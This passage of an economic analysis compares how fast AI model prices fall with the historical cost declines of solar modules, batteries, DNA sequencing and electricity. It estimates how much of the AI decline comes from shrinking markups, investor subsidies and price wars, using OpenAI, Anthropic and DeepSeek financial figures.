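"Times faster" here can't refer to the yearly factors themselves. A fall one-eighteenth as large as 13-fold would be 0.72-fold, which is a rise. The multiples make sense if they compare logarithmic rates. Dividing ln 13 by 18 gives 0.14, or a fall of about 13% a year, which matches the figure for lithium-ion batteries from Ziegler and Trancik. The same conversion gives these approximate rates:

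| Technology | AI is faster by | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 47% |
| Computing | 6 times | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 times | 5% |

The detailed data on AI prices cover only three years, all near the start of its commercial life, while the rate for electricity is an average over a century. Prices can fall much faster in a technology's best few years than they do on average over the long run. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 in October 2011, as laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. That is a fall of about 5.5-fold a year. AI's 13-fold annual fall is still faster, but only about 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

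The cost of DNA sequencing fell about 20-fold in the first of those four years. According to a summary of Roodman's full report, AI prices have fallen faster than those of DNA sequencing "ever fell". This seems to be true of periods of three years or more, but it isn't true of every single year.

The units differ too. Kilowatt-hours and sequenced genomes are quantities, while a benchmark score is a standard that a model either reaches or doesn't, so AI prices fall in jumps. The AI series also uses the cheapest model available at each date, whereas the best-known battery series use average or typical prices. Zhu's index, which is closer to an average, fell by about 52% a year in the first version of the paper and 40% in the revised one. On that measure, AI is getting cheaper somewhat faster than computing and at roughly the same pace as DNA sequencing. A fair rate for comparison probably lies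 between the cheapest-model series and Zhu's index, since the index gives equal weight to models that hardly anyone uses.

AI and computing aren't separate technologies. Cheaper chips lower AI prices by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 each year, so comparing how fast the two get cheaper mostly shows how much software has added to the fall in AI prices.

AI resembles bandwidth more than it resembles the other earlier records. Wavelength-division multiplexing let operators send far more data down fibres that were already in the ground, and a more efficient model lets hosts get more answers from chips they already own. Solar companies have to manufacture every additional watt and usually have to build or refit a factory to use a better method, whereas an AI company can copy a new model onto thousands of chips within hours. This is probably the main reason AI prices can fall so much faster than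 those of solar modules or batteries.

As with solar and batteries, many companies sell AI, at least at the capability levels open-weight models can reach, and engineers can identify the changes that made it cheaper. But the solar data cover fifty years of a product measured in watts and include published studies of production costs. The AI data cover about five years, consist almost entirely of prices, and rely on quality tests that developers can train for.

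## How much of the fall comes from subsidies and price wars?

Almost all the evidence that AI is getting cheaper comes from prices, which also fall when sellers cut their markups. AI companies have fought several price wars, and OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, so lower markups probably explain some of the decline. But there is a limit to how far markups can fall, so they probably explain only a minor part of the decline since 2023, though they could explain most of the decline in a single year.

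### Price umbrellas and shakeouts

In the late 1960s the Boston Consulting Group compared price histories with experience curves and noticed that prices often don't track costs closely. A seller may launch a product below unit cost to win customers. Experience then lowers the cost, but the leading seller keeps the price up because demand is strong and competition weak. The firm called this a price umbrella, since it shelters newcomers with higher costs. Eventually one seller cuts the price to gain customers and the others have to follow. In this shakeout, prices fall faster than costs until the weaker companies leave, and then price and cost fall together.

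Here is an invented example in which unit cost falls by 20% every year:

| Year | Unit cost | Price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 41 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 26 | 29 | 1.1 |

In the first four years, the price falls by only 17% while unit cost falls by 59%. In the two-year shakeout, the price falls by 71% and unit cost by 36%. Anyone who looked only at prices during the shakeout would greatly overestimate progress. But over all six years, price and unit cost fall by almost the same amount (76% and 74%), because sellers pass on during the shakeout the savings they had kept earlier.

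### Solar's shortage and its gluts

Solar modules went through both phases. In the mid-2000s, feed-in tariffs in Germany and later Spain raised demand for purified silicon faster than refiners could expand production. The spot price of silicon rose from under $50 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008, and module prices stayed at around $4 per watt for several years. Module makers did face higher costs, but much of what they paid for silicon was the refiners' markup.

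First Solar makes its modules from cadmium telluride, so it didn't need the silicon that was in short supply. Its unit cost kept falling while its rivals' costs held up the market price. By 2008 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production, was about 54%. The markup is 1/(1 - gross margin), so First Solar's was about 2.2. New silicon refineries and Chinese module factories then ended the shortage, and by 2012 its gross margin was about 25%, a markup of 1.3. This cut First Solar's markup by a factor of about 1.6, while module prices generally fell more than fourfold.

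Chinese state support made the solar shakeout harsher. Around 2010, the state-owned China Development Bank offered solar manufacturers credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars. In 2012 the US imposed duties after its Department of Commerce ruled that Chinese manufacturers were receiving unfair subsidies and selling in America below fair value. Suntech, recently the world's largest solar manufacturer, defaulted on its bonds in 2013.

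The glut that began in 2023 pushed prices below cost again. In October 2024 China's solar industry association calculated that even efficient manufacturers needed 0.68 yuan per watt (about $0.10) to cover their costs, and urged its members not to bid lower. LONGi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan that year on revenue of about 83 billion. Even in one of the worst gluts in the industry's history, its revenue covered roughly nine-tenths of its costs. Selling that far below cost accounts for very little of a thousandfold decline in prices.

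### Subsidies that hide costs and subsidies that lower them

When a government covers a factory's losses or lends to it below market rates, the factory can charge less than its product costs to make, and taxpayers pay the difference. The price falls without any improvement in how the product is made, so it should go back up when the support ends.

A feed-in tariff works differently because it pays the buyer of the module. The manufacturer still has to charge at least its unit cost, so the tariff doesn't hold the module's price below cost. The tariff may raise the price for a while, as happened during the silicon shortage, and any savings come later through higher sales.

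We can separate these effects by checking what happens to prices when support shrinks. Spain cut its feed-in tariffs sharply in late 2008 and Germany cut its own repeatedly in the following years, yet solar modules kept getting cheaper. Support for Chinese factories is harder to judge because it never fully stopped. Some of that money paid for losses, and some of it built large plants that lowered the cost of making modules.

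In AI, most of the subsidy comes from investors rather than governments. Suppose a company charges one cent for an answer that costs two cents to produce, and investors pay the other cent. The low price attracts customers, whose added demand lets the company process requests in fuller batches and makes research into efficiency worth paying for. If the unit cost then drops to 0.8 cents, the company makes a profit at the old price. Because the price stays at one cent throughout, a list of prices would not show that the investors' money first covered part of the cost and then helped to lower it.

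### Price wars

A price war broke out in China in May 2024. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) records that the AI company DeepSeek launched its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Within weeks, Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu and Tencent were giving away access to some of their smaller models. A price of zero is below unit cost and can't be used to estimate what that cost is.

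DeepSeek probably priced V2 above its serving cost. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it set its prices slightly above cost, and V2's mixture-of-experts design and unusually low memory use per conversation made it cheaper to serve.

DeepSeek later published a rare set of cost figures. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its chips processed 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would have cost $87,072. At the full list prices of its reasoning model, R1, the same tokens would have brought in $562,027, about 6.5 times the rental cost. DeepSeek earned much less than that because many people used its models free or at a discount, and the figures leave out training and staff. Even so, R1's list price seems to have been well above the cost of serving it. That price was $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's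 o1.

Du concludes from this comparison that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, but the comparison only partly supports this. R1's price shows that someone could sell a reasoning model cheaply, but o1 may have been larger and more expensive to run.

OpenAI has since made large cuts of its own, starting with an 80% cut to the price of o3 in June 2025. In July 2026, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) links the July 2026 cuts to pressure from open models and customers' growing caution about AI spending.

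OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after launch. If Luna's unit cost didn't change in that time, the new price covers it only if the launch price was at least five times the unit cost, a gross margin of at least 80%. OpenAI's average gross margin is about half that. So either Luna was exceptionally profitable at launch, or its unit cost fell a lot in three weeks, or OpenAI now sells it at a loss. There isn't enough public information to tell which.

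Some prices have gone up. Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash to $0.30 per million tokens in June 2025. DeepSeek raised prices and ended its night-time discounts that September, then cut prices by more than half a few weeks later when it released a more efficient model. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% in February 2026. These increases suggest that some earlier prices were too low to last, but they are small compared with the long-run decline. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a doubling reverses about three months of that decline.

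### Did competition take over in May 2024?

Du argues that technology drove prices down before the Chinese price war and competition drove them down afterward. The evidence is a Chow test on the logarithms of about 60 prices from 2020 to 2026. The test checks whether separate trend lines before and after a given date fit the data much better than a single line. The improvement is greatest for 1 May 2024, with 16 prices before it and 44 after. The F statistic is 5.74, and Du reports a probability of 0.005 that chance alone would produce a value this large.

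That probability is too low because it applies to a date picked in advance, and Du tried many dates and kept the best one. In standard tables for this kind of search, the 5% threshold is an F of about 5.9, so the result narrowly misses significance at that level.

Even if the break is real, it does not show whether competition or better technology caused it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month as DeepSeek-V2, at $5 per million input tokens instead of GPT-4's $30. Both new models may have been much cheaper to run than earlier models of similar quality, and better technology would then explain the break just as well as competition.

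Du also sorts models into tiers by price and measures how fast prices fall in each tier. Flagship models are those above $5 per million input tokens. If a flagship's successor sells for $2, it counts as a mid-tier model, so the method leaves out many of the price cuts it should measure. This helps explain why flagship prices appear to halve only every 3.6 years, compared with every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier. The tiers are also inconsistent, since Du's main example of falling mid-tier prices starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is above the flagship cutoff.

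The paper's productivity estimates have a similar problem. The paper attributes nearly all of the decline to better software and model design, and estimates that productivity quadrupled in 2024. But the calculation uses a model's price in place of the resources needed to run it. If a company halved its price by cutting its markup and changed nothing else, the method would show productivity doubling, so it can't separate the effects of technology from those of competition. May 2024 is still a sensible date for the start of intense price competition, but the known dates of price cuts are better evidence for that than the statistics are.

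### Flat-rate subscriptions

The studies of AI prices use prices per token, which mostly matter to businesses and software developers. Most individuals who pay for AI have a flat-rate subscription. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023, and 张 estimates that consumer subscriptions supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026.

Subscribers pay a flat fee, so their price per token falls as they use more. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to produce. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses two million tokens costs the company $4, so the markup is 5. A subscriber on the same plan who leaves a coding agent running and uses 50 million tokens costs the company $100, so the markup is 0.2. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions in August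 2025, after finding that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models.

Tighter subscription limits effectively raise the price for heavy users, but they don't change the price per token. Stories about unprofitable subscribers are therefore weak evidence that the price studies are wrong. A company that loses money on subscriptions may charge customers who pay per token more to make up for it.

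Anthropic's accounts are more useful here because most of its revenue comes from token use, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17 billion, so they cut Anthropic's average price by roughly 3.4%. At that pace, prices would fall about 13% in a year. Anthropic mainly sells frontier models, while the steepest price series track the lowest price of matching an older model's performance. Still, the price war had not forced Anthropic to cut its prices by anywhere near half.

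### The cost of serving and the cost of everything

The best public figures on markups come from OpenAI. 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, reports that its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion and its cost of revenue, mostly inference, was $3.5 billion. The gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier, so prices rose from about 1.5 to 1.6 times cost. 张 gives a margin of 42% for all of 2025, so it may have slipped slightly since then.

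OpenAI's average markup over the cost of serving its customers thus hardly changed in a year when the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell roughly tenfold. If OpenAI's prices had fallen mainly because it was selling at a growing loss, its gross margin should have collapsed.

The average could hide losses on the cheapest models, which make up a small share of revenue but often set the record low prices. Companies also have some freedom over what they count as a cost of revenue, such as whether to include the cost of serving people who use a chatbot for free. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, which means revenue was about 1.8 times the cost of revenue. That estimate predates Anthropic's public filing and relies on data about its computing.

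OpenAI loses money because it spends far more on developing models than it earns from running them. Research and development cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter. The next table compares each company's revenue with all its operating costs, including training, staff and marketing.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first quarter | $5.7 billion | $15.0 billion | $0.38 |
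| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $19.0 billion | $0.35 |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | about $23.5 billion | $0.43 |
| Anthropic, first quarter | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $0.74 |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $1.09 |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.97 |

OpenAI's third-quarter figure starts from the adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that pay separately. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

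Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

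The high price of short-term computing resembles the high price of silicon during solar's shortage. When chips are scarce, their owners can charge more, and the markup becomes part of their customers' unit costs. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has had gross margins above 70% in recent years, which means it charges more than three times its production costs. If a glut of chips cut that markup, AI would get cheaper to run without any improvement in the technology.

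The largest headline losses have little to do with the cost of AI. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from a rise in the company's value, which increased the recorded value of notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and about $38.5 billion according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The $21 billion figure is $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue. Most of the gap between the two figures is probably accounting charges like Anthropic's.

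Prices that cover only serving costs can keep existing models on sale, but they can't fund better ones. To cover all its third-quarter costs from the same sales, OpenAI would have had to charge about 2.35 times as much. With prices falling 13-fold a year, that increase would undo about four months of the decline. Higher prices would also drive customers away, so OpenAI would need an even larger increase. Still, the estimate suggests that investors' support accounts for months of the price decline, not years.

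Subsidies could account for more of the fall in future. OpenAI had committed to buying an estimated $665 billion of computing through 2030, and Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion. If demand falls short, both companies will have a reason to sell idle capacity at a loss, as owners of unused fibre did around the telecoms crash.

### How much a shrinking markup could explain

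Suppose the price falls by a factor of f each year for T years, while the markup falls by a factor of k over the whole period. Unit cost then falls each year by a factor of

f / k^(1/T)

If a seller's markup drops from 2 to 0.5, k is 4. The seller starts with a gross margin of 50% and ends up spending two dollars for every dollar it earns. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 2,200-fold in three years. Dividing by 4 leaves a 550-fold fall in unit cost, or about 8-fold a year. If the same change in markup happened within a single year, unit cost would fall only 3.25-fold that year.

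| Change in markup | Yearly fall in unit cost over one year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13-fold | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| From 2 to 0.5 | 3.25-fold | 8.2-fold | 9.9-fold |
| From 10 to 0.5 | none (a rise of about 50%) | 4.8-fold | 7.1-fold |

The last row covers the case where a company charges a high premium for being the first to reach a new level of performance. Its starting markup of 10 seems extreme but not absurd, since DeepSeek's figures for R1 imply a list markup of over 6 at a far lower price than OpenAI's. Even then, unit cost would have fallen almost fivefold a year over three years. For shrinking markups to explain the whole three-year fall in price, the markup would have to drop from 2 to less than 0.001, with the seller spending over $1,000 for each dollar of revenue.

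Discounts can more easily explain a modest, short price decline than a steep one lasting several years. If prices fall fivefold a year for three years while the markup falls from 2 to 0.5, unit cost still falls about 3.2-fold a year. Zhu's index for the whole market fell only 1.7-fold a year for 18 months, or about 2.2-fold in total. A markup that fell from 2 to 0.9 would account for all of that decline, so it is very weak evidence that unit cost fell.

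### Prices of open-weight models

Independent hosts of open-weight models have less reason than OpenAI to sell at a loss. They didn't develop the model, and a customer they win with a low price can get the same model from another host. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies offering inference in early 2025 and 90 by late in the year, and more than 20 of them hosted some of the same models. This competition should keep prices close to unit cost.

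An outsider can also roughly check a host's price. The chip in the earlier batching example generates a total of 2,000 tokens a second for 40 customers, or 7.2 million tokens an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about 28 cents. The main uncertainty is how busy the chip is.

These hosts are an imperfect guide because many are young, venture-backed companies, and some offer popular models free to attract business. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero from their data for this reason, but they couldn't identify prices that were above zero and still too low.

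Comparing the price declines for all the best-value models with those for the open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of how much shrinking markups contributed. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all the best-value models and 4.6-fold for the open-weight ones. In competition mathematics, the yearly falls were 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap partly reflects the effect of growing competition on closed models' margins.

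If shrinking markups explained the whole gap, they would account for about 9% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and 37% in mathematics, on a log scale. Markups would have had to shrink by a factor of about 1.3 for GPQA Diamond and 4.2 for mathematics over the 19 months of data. A factor of 4.2 is large but possible, for example if prices fell from four times cost to just below cost.

The confidence intervals overlap so much that the true gap could be zero. Closed developers may also have become more efficient at mathematics than open ones, which would make the effect of markups look too big. But the hosts' own markups probably shrank as the number of hosts grew, so the open-weight trend may include some of the effect it is supposed to exclude, which would make that effect look too small. The sudden price drop in the middle band of GPQA Diamond scores didn't occur among open-weight models,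 which does suggest that competition contributed to it.

Lower markups probably explain only part of the 90% discount on open models. If open and closed models with the same benchmark scores cost the same to run, and open hosts charged 1.2 times their costs, closed providers would be charging 12 times theirs, for a gross margin of 92%. OpenAI's actual margin is around 40%. That figure includes subscriptions, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Closed models are probably more expensive to run, or better in ways that benchmarks miss.

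The discount can still distort a price series when an open model replaces a closed one as the cheapest way to reach a score. In the worst case, the whole discount is the closed model's markup, and the recorded price falls tenfold with no change in unit cost. Removing that factor of ten from three years of 13-fold annual declines leaves a 6-fold annual decline, but removing it from a single year leaves only a 1.3-fold decline, about what better chips alone would deliver.
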